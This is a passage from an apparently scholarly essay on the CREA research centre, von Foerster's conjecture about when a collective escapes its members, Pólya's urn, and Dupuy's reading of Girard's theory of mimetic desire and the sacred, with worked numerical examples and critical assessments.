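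Atlan founded a partner laboratory, the Laboratoire de dynamique des réseaux, which studied networks of automata such as his Boolean ones and supplied CREA with formal models until it closed in 1987. Lavallée writes that this work served as a basis for neo-connectionism, the approach to AI based on networks of simplified neurons. That gives the laboratory rather too much credit, because the French group belonged to a movement already under way elsewhere. A chronology by Livet, which Lavallée reprints, lists Hinton and Anderson's book on associative memory in 1981 and Hopfield's networks in 1982, the year the laboratory opened.

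Livet and Stengers meanwhile directed a study of self-organization that lasted more than three years. They traced the idea from 1943 to 1983 through cybernetics, embryology, thermodynamics and the mathematics of networks. CREA published the study in its own notebooks in 1985 and 1986, but few people outside the centre could get copies. Lavallée took his account of Weiss from this study.

### From autonomy to cognition

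By 1984 CREA had begun to change direction. Lavallée cites an intellectual reason, Dupuy's conclusion that no single person or office holds an autonomous society together, so the result of everyone's interactions is largely unpredictable. The researchers turned to the rules, norms and conventions that people learn and use to coordinate, instead of trying to model that result.

The economist André Orléan, for example, studied how conventions steady a market. Traders who look only at one another may copy each other into a speculative bubble. A convention gives them a shared expectation before they start. Similarly, depositors who all assume the state will repay them have little reason to watch the queue at the bank. This work was an advance, but it also weakened the original thesis. If trade requires a common framework inherited from culture, as Orléan and his colleagues argued, then traders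 do not produce all of their order by trading.

About ten new researchers arrived in 1987, most of them specialists in epistemology and cognitive science, the study of how minds and machines process information. They included the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the philosopher Pierre Jacob. The centre kept its initials but became the Centre de recherche en épistémologie appliquée, with "applied" replacing "autonomy". Joëlle Proust, one of its philosophers, wrote that everyone admitted cognitive science was the "open sesame" to grants. Lavallée denies that the change was opportunistic, since it had been in preparation since 1984. CREA therefore didn't change course overnight, but money could still have been a motive. An interdisciplinary centre had good reason to worry about its funding, because the CNRS gave only 5 per cent of its funds to interdisciplinary subjects and evaluated CREA five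 separate times in 1988.

After its change of direction, CREA helped design the doctorate in cognitive science that began in Paris in 1989, the first in France. Dupuy also credits the centre with the research that led to the French edition of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, and with the economics of conventions, which he traces to a critique of economics based on Girard's anthropology. Cerisy hosted a colloquium on Girard's theory in 1983.

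By 2013 Dupuy was speaking of CREA in the past tense. He called it a "productive failure", meaning that the plan failed but left room for useful accidents. He had wanted more coherence and, "thank God", had not achieved it. But he also called it a waste that the psychologists who studied reasoning and the economists who studied rationality never worked together. It is hard to say whether the lack of coherence helped, since there was no more coherent version of CREA to compare it with.

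His judgment on the Cerisy programme is harsher. He says it repeated the first cyberneticians' attempt to make a very general and abstract theory interdisciplinary all by itself, and that the attempt "did not really take". Economists could fairly answer that they had been thinking about spontaneous order long before. Research on self-organization now flourishes separately in theoretical biology, the physics of disordered systems, new theories of the market and geography. Lavallée's survey of CREA's work after 1987 covers language, perception of norms, scientific method and the value of literature as knowledge, but it includes nobody still working on whether a society can hold together without a religious foundation.

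## Von Foerster's conjecture: when does a collective escape its members? 1976–1987

In May 1976, Dupuy presented a conjecture to the Groupe des Dix. According to this conjecture, the more rigid the ties between people in a group are, the more easily an outsider can predict what the group will do, and the more the group appears to its members as a force they cannot influence. Dupuy said that von Foerster had made the conjecture in Cuernavaca, as a comment on Illich's attack on large institutions.

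*La société recommandée* (Chavalarias, 2012) quotes the remark as Dupuy reported it. Von Foerster calls rigid ties "trivial". By his definition, the more trivial the ties in a group, the less an observer who already knows how everyone else behaves will learn from watching one more person. In Atlan's example of the two depositors, B's tie to A is rigid as long as B copies A without mistakes, and the bad telephone line loosens it.

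The conjecture concerns what an observer can predict about a collective and what a member can control. An analyst who knows the depositors' thresholds can predict a bank run. A depositor who makes the same forecast can't use it to stop the run, even though the run consists only of what she and the others do because they expect it. In this account, von Foerster admits that the conjecture sounds paradoxical, because we expect to be able to control what we can predict.

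The sociologist Fabian Muniesa reports in *Estrangement of Meaning in a Wealth of Information* (2025) that von Foerster never stated the idea directly in his published work, including *Observing Systems*, the 1981 collection to which Dupuy refers his readers. Muniesa concludes that the idea is entirely Dupuy's. This may go slightly too far, since von Foerster could have said it without publishing it, and Dupuy was already crediting him with it in the year of their conversation. But Dupuy is the only witness, and "alienation", his word for what happens to the members, has no counterpart in von Foerster's book.

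### Trivial and non-trivial machines

Von Foerster did publish the distinction the conjecture draws on, between trivial and non-trivial machines. A trivial machine's output depends only on its present input, while a non-trivial machine's output also depends on an internal state that changes as the machine runs. He complained that schools turn children from non-trivial machines into trivial ones by asking only questions whose answers are already known.

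A depositor who plans to leave whenever more than 30 per cent of the others do is a trivial machine in this sense. The depositor from Ashby's argument, whose threshold drops to 20 per cent after her first scare, is a non-trivial one:

| Others who plan to leave | Her state | What she plans | Her next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | Calm | Stay | Calm |
| 40 per cent | Calm | Leave | Scared |
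| 25 per cent | Scared | Leave | Scared |
| 40 per cent | Scared | Leave | Scared |

If the share goes from 25 to 40 per cent and back to 25, the first depositor plans to stay, then leave, then stay, while the second plans to stay, then leave, then still leave. Chance plays no part in this table, although Muniesa describes non-trivial machines as "probabilistic". Anyone who knows the table and the second depositor's present state can predict her response exactly.

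The number of possible machines grows very fast once they have states. With x inputs and y outputs, there are yˣ trivial machines, because each input can lead to any of the outputs. With z states, a machine's table has x·z rows, and each row specifies one of y outputs and one of z next states, so there are (y·z)ˣᶻ possible machines.

| Number of inputs, outputs and states | Trivial machines | Non-trivial machines |
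|---|---|---|
| 2 of each | 4 | 256 |
| 3 of each | 27 | about 387 million |
| 4 of each | 256 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 of each | 10 billion | 10²⁰⁰ |

Some of these tables describe the same behaviour, since renaming the states changes the table but not what the machine does. With four states, accounting for renaming reduces the count by a factor of at most 24. A computer checking a million four-state tables per second would need more than half a million years to check them all.

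This makes non-trivial machines look more mysterious than they are, because an experimenter doesn't have to check the tables one by one. Each output she observes can rule out up to three quarters of the remaining candidates, so a few dozen well-chosen trials might be enough to identify a four-state machine. The main difficulties are that she may not know how many states the machine has and may be unable to return it to an earlier state. For example, she can't repeat the experiment on a depositor who has panicked, because the depositor never becomes calm again.

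### The 1987 theorem

Eleven years after the conversation in Cuernavaca, Moshe Koppel, Atlan and Dupuy published *Von-Foerster's conjecture* (1987). They ask how the actions of many independent but interconnected agents contribute to a global behaviour. They model a system with probabilistic automata, restate the conjecture using formal definitions from information theory, and prove it. The works they cite range from Illich's book on energy and Shannon's paper on communication to studies of insect colonies and ecosystems.

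A probabilistic automaton has inputs, states and outputs like the depositor in the table, but each row gives probabilities instead of one certain result. A scared depositor who sees that 25 per cent of the others plan to leave might leave with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise stay. The probabilities make rigidity a matter of degree, as the phrase "the more trivial" in the conjecture requires. They also distinguish rigid ties from trivial machines. The scared depositor in the original table is a non-trivial machine, yet her behaviour is completely rigid for anyone who knows her state.

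A proof shows what follows from a set of definitions, but not whether the quantity called alienation is properly named. That can depend heavily on the definition chosen.

### Ten people in a ring

Suppose ten people sit in a ring and each says yes or no once a minute. In a rigid ring, each person repeats what the neighbour on their left said a minute earlier. If seven people say yes at the start, the seven yeses travel round the ring for ever, and an outsider who has heard one round can predict every later round.

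In a looser ring, everyone follows the same rule but gets it wrong 11 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Like depositor B on the bad telephone line, each of the ten people adds 0.5 bits of uncertainty, so an outsider who has just heard one round has 10 × 0.5 = 5 bits of uncertainty about the next. If everyone errs half the time, the uncertainty is 10 bits and the outsider can predict nothing. The uncertainties add up this way only if the errors are independent. If a loud noise made all ten people err together 11 per cent of the time, each would be as unreliable as before, but the outsider would have only 0.5 bits of uncertainty.

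For the outsider, then, the ring behaves as the conjecture says. For the members, we could measure how much each one matters by counting what it adds to the next round that the last round had not already determined. This comes to 0 bits in the rigid ring and 0.5 bits in the looser one, so the members of the rigid ring contribute nothing, again as the conjecture says. But on this measure the two halves of the conjecture are the same fact, because the outsider's 5 bits are just the ten members' half-bits added together.

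We could instead measure influence by what happens when a member breaks the rule on purpose. Suppose one person says no, once, after her neighbour has said yes. In the rigid ring, everyone after her repeats the no, and the number of yeses drops from seven to six for good. In the looser ring, other people's mistakes wipe out her choice. Its effect is multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.11 = 0.78 at every step, so after ten steps it changes the chance of a yes by only about 8 percentage points (0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.08). On this measure a member has more influence in the rigid ring, the opposite of the conjecture.

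A defender could reply that automata in a rigid ring never break the rule. But people can, and rigid organizations are often vulnerable when they do. Muniesa illustrates the conjecture by comparing a craft workshop with an assembly line, where the work means little to the workers but an engineer overseeing it can understand the whole process. Yet one worker can hold up the whole line by stopping, whereas the workshop is hardly affected when a potter takes the day off.

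Muniesa is more interested in meaning than in influence. In his version, the more people find to interpret in one another's behaviour, the harder it is for an outside observer to see order in it. When an outsider can understand the whole system, its members' interactions mean little to them. His other example contrasts a bazaar's stalls, alleys and voices with an electronic auction in which an algorithm sorts anonymous bids.

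The auction fits Muniesa's version better than it fits the original. The sorting rule is rigid, but the bidders can be as unpredictable as hagglers, and an economist who understands the rule perfectly may still be unable to forecast the price. A choir is a problem for both versions. Anyone who has the score and hears the other voices can predict nearly every note an alto sings, but she doesn't usually experience the music as alien or meaningless, because she chose to join and knows what the rules are for. There is almost no uncertainty about her next note, so measuring that uncertainty can't distinguish her from the worker on the assembly line.

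### An urn and a music market

Chavalarias thinks experiments have confirmed the conjecture. He begins with Pólya's urn, a model Dupuy likes to use. The urn starts with one blue ball and one white ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. In the run Chavalarias shows, the share of blue balls fluctuates at first and then settles at about 80 per cent. Every final share from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely at the start, and another run would settle somewhere else, but a creature living in the urn might think something was steering the balls towards this figure.

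The urn explains the members' powerlessness better than the ring does, because it shows that influence depends on when somebody arrives. If the first ball drawn is blue rather than white, the expected final share of blue is 33 percentage points higher. By the hundredth draw, the difference is about 1 point. Latecomers can therefore hardly change the result, although it consists entirely of draws like their own. "Alienation" covers both a mistaken belief in a hidden plan and a real lack of influence. If the creature in the urn learns the rule, it will lose the belief but still won't be able to move the share.

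The experiment Chavalarias relies on most is an artificial music market that Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in *Science* in 2006. More than 14,000 participants could listen to songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some participants saw no information about other people's choices. Others saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and some of them also saw the songs ranked by downloads. The researchers ran several separate markets under the same conditions. The more participants knew about others' choices, the more they agreed about which songs were good, and the more predictable the hits looked afterwards. But different markets produced different hits, and the winners became harder to predict as social influence grew.

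A later analysis of the same data looked at the markets as an outsider would, and found that under strong social influence a small part of the download history was enough to predict how a market would end. Together, these results support the conjecture only after a correction. Strong ties can make a collective harder to predict before it starts moving, but they make it easier to predict once the outsider has seen the first few moves, as with the urn.

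The experiment gives less support to the claim about the members. It recorded ratings and downloads, which don't show whether anyone saw the charts as a force with a life of its own. A participant who downloaded the top song may have thought she was just following good advice.

### Platforms and generative AI

In 1976 nobody could observe a whole society from outside in much detail. Chavalarias argues that digital records have changed this, and that recommendation systems also make people's ties more rigid. He reports that 60 per cent of purchases on Netflix followed a recommendation. His harsher example of outside observation is Eagle, a French surveillance system that allowed Muammar Gaddafi's government to intercept Libya's electronic communications before the 2011 revolution.

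Muniesa goes further and writes as if the conjecture had become the business model of the technology industry. Users rate, match and "like" one another on a platform, while the company that runs it observes their observations and profits from them. He thinks society has taken on the shape that cybernetics once imagined, with deplorable results, but he doesn't think this makes cybernetics a good theory of society.

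This describes the imbalance between users and platforms well, but von Foerster's outsider only predicts, whereas the company running a platform also decides what users see. If users lose influence over what becomes popular, the company may gain it, in which case the collective has escaped its members but not the company. The company can also choose how rigid to make the ties. Chavalarias cites models based on Pólya's urn in which recommendations either narrow or widen what people consume, depending on the settings. He also quotes business advice that shops selling single items should recommend safe choices, while subscription services can risk surprising their customers.

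Muniesa borrows an example from the historian of economics Philip Mirowski to show that information theory leaves out meaning. The string "qxvy/zz2j" contains more information than the word "Mississippi". The string has about 26.5 bits and the word about 20, based on how often each character occurs within its own string. Shannon's measure is not meant to capture meaning, so this is a problem only for those who want to measure the loss of meaning in bits.

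In the same essay, Muniesa interprets the "hallucinations" of generative AI, the false statements that models present as fact, as a form of alienation affecting the observing apparatus. On this view, a model fails because the society that supplied its data is not yet trivial enough for it. The suggestion is clever but doesn't explain some ordinary errors. An obscure chemist's date of birth is perfectly rigid, yet a model may still invent one because the date appears too rarely in its data. Muniesa's argument works better for machine-made images, which draw on the stereotypes that already fill online culture and exaggerate them. If people then imitate the images, they will become more predictable to the next model.

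The same theory can support a more hopeful politics. In *Non-trivial machines in control societies*, León Casero argues that critics who see cybernetic societies only as systems of control have considered only first-order cybernetics. He uses von Foerster's non-trivial machines to bring out the emancipatory side of Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari's philosophy, and argues that emancipation doesn't require opposing cybernetic societies. But a non-trivial machine can be hard to predict without being free. The depositor with a changeable threshold is such a machine, and after her first scare a smaller rumour is enough to make her withdraw her money.

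## Dupuy and Girard: how societies produce what stands above them

Von Foerster's conjecture concerns when people lose control of a collective that consists only of them. It doesn't explain why they would take this collective for an outside power or pray to it. Dupuy looked for an explanation in the work of René Girard (1923–2015), who trained as a historian in Paris and taught literature in the United States. In 1979 Dupuy and Dumouchel published a book that applied Girard's ideas to the economy, and Dupuy later combined these ideas with the theory of self-organization.

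### From imitation to the sacred

Girard started from novels, arguing in *Mensonge romantique et vérité romanesque* (1961) that Cervantes, Stendhal, Flaubert, Dostoevsky and Proust had all noticed something that most people hide from themselves. The characters in these novels want a thing because somebody else wants it, although we believe that we want things for their qualities. Don Quixote lets Amadis, the hero of the romances he reads, decide what a knight should want. *La théorie girardienne et la rationalité chrétienne* (Counet, 2013) describes the pattern as a triangle of imitator, model and object. This mimetic desire differs from hunger and other appetites, whose objects don't depend on what anyone else wants.

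Don Quixote can't quarrel with his model, Amadis, who exists only in books, but a model who lives next door can become a rival. If both neighbours want a mass-produced car, each can buy one, but if both want the finest house in the village, the model becomes an obstacle. His efforts to keep the house make it look more worth having, and the imitator's interest confirms the model's own desire for it. In effect, the model gives two contradictory orders, "imitate me" and "don't imitate me". Soon each man is imitating the other, and the harder they try to differ, the more alike they become. By then the house hardly matters to them.

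In 1972 Girard extended this to whole communities in *Violence and the Sacred*. Rivalries spread by imitation, as each blow provokes another and each side calls on its relatives. The ranks and roles that kept people from wanting the same things lose their force. Girard thought people fight because they have become alike, not, as most of us assume, because they are different.

In Dupuy's account in *Religion* (2009), everyone is at war with everyone else at the height of the crisis, until their hatreds converge on one person. Imitation can bring this about because, although two people can't both own the same house, any number of people can hate the same man. One accusation attracts a second accuser, and two accusers attract a third more easily. The group kills the victim, who is no guiltier than anybody else, and then nobody has an enemy left to fight.

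The killers don't understand what ended the fighting. They remember disorder while the man was alive and peace once he was dead, so they credit him with both and come to see him as supernatural. Religion then develops as myths, prohibitions and rites. Myths tell the story as the killers saw it. Prohibitions forbid the conduct that led to the crisis. Rites reenact the crisis and end it by killing a substitute, at first a human being and later an animal. Because a rite has to stage the disorder before it can end it, this would explain why some festivals require incest or foods that are forbidden at other times.

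For Girard, the sacred is the group's own violence, which its members mistake for an outside power. In 1898 the sociologists Henri Hubert and Marcel Mauss had pointed out that killing the victim is a crime because he is sacred, but he wouldn't be sacred unless someone were going to kill him. Girard avoids this circularity by arguing that the first killing came before anyone thought the victim sacred.

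This works only if the killers believe their victim is guilty. Girard held that the Gospels undermined this belief by telling the story of a collective killing from the side of an innocent victim, and that sacrifice has protected people less and less ever since. Dupuy, who calls himself an "intellectual Christian" but belongs to no church, agrees. Dumouchel is more doubtful. In the interview *René Girard and Philosophy* (Dumouchel and Wilmes, 2017), he remarks that telling a lynch mob its victim is innocent isn't enough to stop it, because false information is not the only cause of its violence. He also sees a gap in the theory, which jumps from ancient societies without a state to the present. Girard thought the courts, which take the right of revenge away from families, had replaced sacrifice in keeping the peace, and Dupuy and Dumouchel added the market.

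### How desire makes its object

In Girard's theory, people copy their desires from others, whose desires are also copies, so it is hard to see how anyone first came to want anything. Several critics thought this was a flaw in Girard's logic, but Dupuy, in an article that Counet quotes, called it the most promising part of the theory.

Suppose two neighbours each want a horse exactly as much as the other seems to. If a and b measure the two desires, then a = b and b = a. Any number solves these equations, so the men could be equally indifferent or equally obsessed. Now suppose each wants the horse 20 per cent more than the other seems to. If both start at 0, they stay there. But if one mistakes a glance for a sign of interest and starts at 1, the desire grows to 1.2 and then 1.44 as they react to each other in turn. After 25 rounds it has passed 95, even if the horse is lame.

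Dupuy's own example comes from Stendhal's *The Red and the Black*. Monsieur de Rênal, the mayor of a small town, wrongly believes that his rival Valenod plans to hire Julien Sorel as a tutor. Rênal hires Julien to forestall him, and then Valenod wants Julien too. Dupuy calls Rênal's fear a "noise", because some other name could just as well have occurred to him. As in von Foerster's box of magnets, a disturbance without a pattern grows into one because of the nature of the parts, in this case two vain men who watch each other.

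Girard thought Dupuy went too far. He replied that if desire created its objects, we would perceive only the objects we desire, and we plainly perceive others. This objection applies only to Dupuy's strongest wording, in which desire creates the object from nothing. Julien existed before Rênal worried about him, and the rivalry only made him worth having. Even that value didn't come from nothing, because Rênal already had children to educate.

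Dupuy describes the origin of the sacred as self-organization of the same kind. In *Crisis and the Sacred* (2013), he personifies violence, writing that it creates a distance from itself so as to limit itself, and compares this to the biblical phrase about Satan expelling Satan. In literal terms, people kill a man, come to fear the power they ascribe to him, and out of fear keep rules that stop them from killing one another. No outside agent imposes this order, and no member of the group intends it. Dupuy uses the general term "self-transcendence" for the process by which something people make together comes to stand over them as if it were independent.

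The peace in Girard's community depends on its members' false belief about where that peace came from. A member who read Girard and believed him would take part in the next sacrifice with a bad conscience, or refuse. The magnetic cubes' structure doesn't depend on any belief, and explaining magnetism doesn't change how they behave. Self-transcendence is therefore a harder case than order from noise, because the participants' own description of the system is one of the causes that keep it going.

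### The leader and the panic

Dupuy uses a reading of Freud's *Group Psychology and the Analysis of the Ego* (1921) to explain how a group can produce its own point of reference. Freud took the army and the church as his models of a crowd. In both, he argued, the members love the leader, and this shared love overcomes the self-love that would otherwise drive them apart.

Dupuy found two puzzles in Freud's account of crowds. First, the leader seems to keep the self-love that everyone else has given up. Second, Freud says that when the leader disappears and panic breaks out, the ties between the members break and they all look after themselves, yet a crowd looks most like a crowd when it stampedes.

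Dupuy solves both puzzles with what he calls an endogenous fixed point, a reference point that a group produces through its own interactions but takes to be external. On this view, people look to the leader because other people do. His charisma is an effect of his position, not its cause. Even his self-love is imitated, because he desires himself as a result of everyone showing him that he is desirable.

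An invented model shows how this could work. Ten people are in a room, and every minute each of them turns to whoever was getting the most attention a minute earlier. If all ten are looking to Anna, they will still be looking to her a minute later, so this is a fixed point in the mathematical sense too. There are nine other such states, one for each of the other people. Anna's talents play no part in the rule. Because she follows the same rule as everyone else, she also attends to herself, which makes her appear vain.

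The model shows that a leader's self-absorption can be an effect of the crowd, but not that it usually is. Suppose three people look to Anna at the start because she alone knows the way out, and the other seven look to seven different people. After one minute all ten will look to her. Her knowledge determined which fixed point the group reached, but it doesn't explain why the group stays there. To find out whether a real leader was a cause or an effect, one could watch what happens when the followers learn that she doesn't know the way.

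Dupuy says that in a panic the group replaces one fixed point with another, the movement of the crowd itself. If Anna has gone, the room has two doors, and everyone runs for the door that most people are running for, then "all run left" and "all run right" are both fixed points. To each person the rush feels like a force from outside, though it consists only of people who reason the same way. A bank run likewise takes depositors from one fixed point, "all stay", to another, "all leave". Dupuy adds that the sociologist Émile Durkheim had noticed something similar in moments of collective excitement, when society seems to its members as external and unpredictable as a god.

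If Dupuy is right, Freud was correct that affection between members of a crowd disappears in a panic, but wrong that they stop influencing one another. This is a better account of the stampede than Freud's, but Dupuy argues for it from Freud's text rather than from observed panics. Observation could settle the matter, because frightened people who act independently should choose a door based only on where they stand and what they can see of the exits, while people who follow the crowd should pack into one doorway even when another is clear.

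### Order that contains its own reversal

The crowd produces the leader but imagines that the leader produced the crowd. Dupuy calls this a tangled hierarchy, a phrase he took from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) by the American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In an ordinary hierarchy, control runs only downward, as when a general commands a captain, but in a tangled one the lower level also produces the higher level that governs it.

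Dupuy finds a related pattern wherever a social order allows for its own reversal. When a crisis threatened the Roman Republic, the Senate suspended the laws and handed the government to a dictator for a limited time. In Brazil, according to the anthropologist Roberto da Matta, daily life is strictly ranked, but during carnival the ranks dissolve and everyone becomes a rootless individual. Yet this is also when Brazilians feel the weight of society as a whole most strongly. Brazilian progressives complain that carnival serves the people in power, which is plausible because the disorder starts and ends on schedule.

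Dupuy sums this up with a pun on the verb "to contain", which means both to have inside and to hold back. Religion contains violence in both senses, since a sacrifice is a killing that is supposed to prevent other killings. Family loyalty does too, since it normally keeps cousins at peace but draws them all into the feud after a murder. The violence that keeps order can differ very little from the violence that threatens it. A state that executes a criminal insists that the nation, not the hangman, is acting. Dupuy writes that when an executioner insulted Saddam Hussein on the scaffold, the execution suddenly looked like revenge.

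Any blood sacrifice includes violence, but a rite might well do so without holding violence back. Whether it restrains violence is a question of fact, and the pun on "contain" makes it easy to assume the answer without checking.

Two other French thinkers described the same kind of reversal and drew opposite conclusions from it. The anthropologist Louis Dumont, who studied the caste system in India, held that a society comes before its parts. The Brahmin represents the sacred and so ranks above the king, but in worldly matters, which the society ranks below the sacred, the king ranks above the Brahmin. Dumont took this reversal as proof that both belong to one whole, which assigns each his place.

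The philosopher Jacques Derrida used such reversals to argue that no whole is self-sufficient. One of his examples is Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates ranks writing below direct knowledge of the truth. But when Socrates has to describe that knowledge, he calls it something "written in the soul of the learner". Philosophy therefore needs writing, which Plato wanted to exclude from it. Derrida used the word "supplement" for something that is both excluded and needed in this way.

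Dupuy thinks Dumont and Derrida each saw half of the process. Dumont starts with a finished society, so he never asks how it formed. Derrida sees the crisis beneath every order but not that the same process can build an order. Dupuy found a third reading in Varela's theory of autonomous systems, where the tangle is how a whole brings itself into being. In 1986 he and Varela held a conference at Stanford on origin stories, from that of the universe to that of money. The deconstructionists they invited, who held that questions about origins are meaningless, declined.

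In the conference volume, a Professor McKenna nevertheless tries to reconcile Derrida with Girard. Dumouchel (1992) replied that McKenna's paper was really about nuclear extermination, a violence that no social order can come out of. In Girard's theory, then, a killing can found a community only if enough people survive it, stop fighting and remember it.

Dupuy's reading improves on the other two because it requires a process. But three readers can draw three conclusions from the same pattern, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which is right. Dupuy's main claim, which he presents as a supposition, is that one could show that an order arises and breaks down by the same mechanism. One can show this for the depositors, because a single rule produces both the calm and the run, but nobody has written down such a rule for carnival.

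### What Pólya's urn shows and leaves out

The simplest mathematical picture of a reference point that a group makes for itself is the urn of the Hungarian mathematician George Pólya, which starts with one blue ball and one white ball and gains another of the drawn colour at each draw. After two draws it holds four balls:

| First two draws | Probability | Share of blue |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, blue | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 3/4 |
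| Blue, white | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 1/2 |
| White, blue | 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 1/2 |
| White, white | 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 1/4 |

Two of the rows lead to a share of 1/2, so the shares 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 each have a probability of 1/3. They stay equally likely however long the drawing goes on. After n draws the urn holds n + 2 balls, of which anything from 1 to n + 1 may be blue. Suppose these n + 1 possibilities are equally likely. The urn can reach k blue balls at the next draw in two ways. Either it has k − 1 and somebody draws blue, or it has k and somebody draws white. The probability is

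1/(n + 1) × [(k − 1)/(n + 2) + (n + 2 − k)/(n + 2)] = 1/(n + 2)

which doesn't depend on k. The possibilities are therefore equally likely after the next draw as well, and after every later one.

In any single run, though, the share of blue balls settles down. On average the next draw leaves it unchanged, because an urn that is 80 per cent blue will give a blue ball 80 per cent of the time. Each new ball also changes the share less than the one before. If an urn is 80 per cent blue when it holds 100 balls, its final share will typically be within about 4 percentage points of that. With 10,000 balls, the margin is about 0.4 points. The share stabilizes at a value that nothing determined beforehand, which is what Dupuy means by an endogenous fixed point.

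But nobody could discover this by watching the draws. In a second, imaginary urn, a hidden official picks a number p between 0 and 1 before the first draw, with all values equally likely, and then makes every draw blue with probability p, whatever the urn contains. The chance of two blues is the average of p², which is 1/3. The chance of blue and then white is the average of p(1 − p), which is 1/6. Both figures match the table, and the two urns also give the same probabilities for longer sequences. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) proves a general result of this kind for careers. For every model in which success comes from talent, there is a model in which past success makes further success more likely, and vice versa, with the same predictions about the record over time.

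This helps Dupuy explain how people can go on believing in an outside power, because somebody who believes that destiny fixed the share at the start will forecast the draws exactly as well as somebody who knows the rule. But it also hurts his case, because a sociologist who has only the record can't prove that the destiny was an illusion. To test it, she has to intervene. If she adds three extra blue balls to Pólya's urn early on, the expected final share of blue rises under the rule, but it doesn't change if a hidden official fixed the share at the start. The artificial music market experiment did something comparable by running several markets side by side.

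The urn also leaves out most of what Girard describes. It settles on a mixture because balls never change colour, whereas Girard's crowd ends in unanimity. In a closer model, ten people each accuse a different neighbour, and every minute one of them, chosen at random, adopts the accusation of another, also chosen at random. Eventually all ten make the same accusation, because unanimity is the only state they never leave. At the start, each of the accused has a one in ten chance of becoming the victim. If three people begin by accusing the same man, his chance is three in ten.

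Even this model has no rivalry, which is a serious omission because in Girard's theory rivalry makes the group need a victim. *The Child of Fortune*, which applies Dupuy's idea to ancient Athens, treats envy as the main feedback in the process. Neither model includes a death or anyone's belief that a god is at work. The rule of imitation is also fixed in advance, whereas real people change their minds about whom to copy. In Chavalarias's (2004) metamimetic games, the mix of imitation rules arises within the model instead of being assumed. The draws also cannot add a new colour. Castoriadis would have thought this the worst gap, because he held that societies create new meanings. *Autotranscendence and Creative Organization* (2007), which compares him with Dupuy, likewise concludes that self-transcendence leaves a further problem of self-creation.

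### The 1983 colloquium and the objections to Girard

Two years after the meeting on self-organization, Cerisy held a colloquium on Girard's work, and Dumouchel edited the proceedings, *Violence et vérité autour de René Girard* (1985). Atlan contributed a paper, published in English as *Founding Violence and Divine Referent* (1988), which discusses Jonah, Job and the Exodus. The Hebrew Bible is a delicate subject for Girard's theory because the theory gives the Gospels a unique role. Centuries before the Gospels, Job insists on his innocence against friends who tell him he must have deserved his misfortunes. Girard, who published his own book on Job in 1985, counted Job as part of the same revelation.

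Lucien Scubla, an anthropologist at CREA, raised a similar doubt in *Ménon, la logique sacrificielle et le problème de L'interprétation* (1986), where he suggests that Plato may have denounced sacrifice as forcefully as the Gospels did. If so, Girard would have to give up the claim that only the Bible exposed the mechanism, but the mechanism could still be real.

It is harder to say whether anyone can test Girard's theory, because the first murders, if they happened, left no witnesses except the killers. Girard therefore defended the theory by arguing that it explains much with little, and compared it with Darwin's. Dumouchel accepts this defence and goes further, regarding the theory as a paradigm in the sense used by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, an achievement that guides further research. He says that nobody can falsify a paradigm, and that researchers can only find out in the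 long run whether it is fruitful.

The comparison with Darwin is too generous. Biologists can watch populations change, and a fossil in the wrong layer of rock would have counted against Darwin's theory. It is much harder to find a myth that would count against Girard's. In Euripides, a messenger reports that Iphigenia vanished from the altar and that a deer lay there in her place. Dupuy takes this miracle as a cover for a killing. He may be right, but if a myth with a murder supports the theory, and a myth without one also supports it because the tellers covered the murder up, then myths can't test the theory. Counet notes that Girard also explained his critics' disagreement by saying that they refuse to admit their own desires are imitations.

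The anthropologist Pascal Boyer offers a rival to Girard's theory. He argues that religion is a by-product of mental abilities that evolved for other purposes. Our ancestors needed to notice predators and prey, so people readily see an agent behind events, even when there is none. Dupuy objects in *Religion* that Boyer treats religion as a set of beliefs and says almost nothing about ritual. The objection is fair, since a tendency to see hidden agents doesn't explain why festivals require acts that the law forbids. But both theories could be right, Boyer's about why people believe in gods and Girard's about why they sacrifice victims to them.

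Historians could test Girard's claim that a collective killing brings peace by comparing communities before and after a lynching. If the killings mostly led to more violence, that would count against him, but he could reply that the mechanism has stopped working because modern mobs no longer fully believe in their victims' guilt. The comparison would therefore need societies that Christianity had not reached, and few of those kept records. Dupuy suspects that countless communities destroyed themselves through internal violence. This would explain why the survivors all have religion, but the communities that failed have left no myths to compare.

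Scubla's best-known objection is to Girard's claim that all desire is imitative. He admires the 1961 book, which shows that imitation is a very important part of desire, but he doubts that it is the whole. His main counterexample is parents' love for their children. A couple may decide to have three children because their friends have three, but it is hard to name a model whom a mother copies in loving her son year after year. Counet adds the example of a small child devoted to one particular stuffed toy. According to Counet, Girard briefly admitted that parental love might be an exception, though he seldom made such admissions. Scubla noticed that the exceptions all involve relations between generations, so he thought an additional hypothesis might repair the theory. The concession weakens Girard's theory less than he seems to have feared, because a theory of crowds needs rivals to copy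 one another's desires, and parents and small children usually aren't rivals.

Scubla also asked whether a formal model would make Girard's crisis easier to understand, and he tried one out on Plato's *Meno*. The dialogue starts with two speakers, Socrates and Meno. A slave joins them and for a while takes his master's place. Then Anytus arrives, and the discussion with him turns into a quarrel. By the end nobody can tell Socrates from the Sophists, and Anytus is making barely veiled threats against him. Scubla reads this as a sacrificial crisis, with a growing crowd, a loss of differences and a victim.

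He then matches it to the cusp, one of the shapes in Thom's catastrophe theory. A simple case is

x³ − 3x = b

Let b stand for the rivalry in a group and x for how far its members agree on a victim. As b rises from −3 to 2, x rises slowly from about −2.1 to −1. If b rises any further, x jumps to 2, because the equation has no nearer solution. This looks very much like Girard's story, in which hatreds build up slowly and then converge all at once.

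Explaining anything with this equation would require a way to measure b and x and evidence that they obey it, and Scubla doesn't attempt to provide either. He points out that the same shape fits predation, castration and, on his reading, Plato's works as a whole. It would also fit an avalanche. Scubla knew the danger of applying one idea to everything, and he mocked Newton's followers for spending a century interpreting every natural phenomenon as a kind of attraction. He concluded that Girard's logic of sacrifice needs to be grounded in a more powerful theory of nature, perhaps one like Thom's, and that all the work of building it remained to be done.

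## Dupuy's critique of Smith and Hayek: is unplanned order good order?

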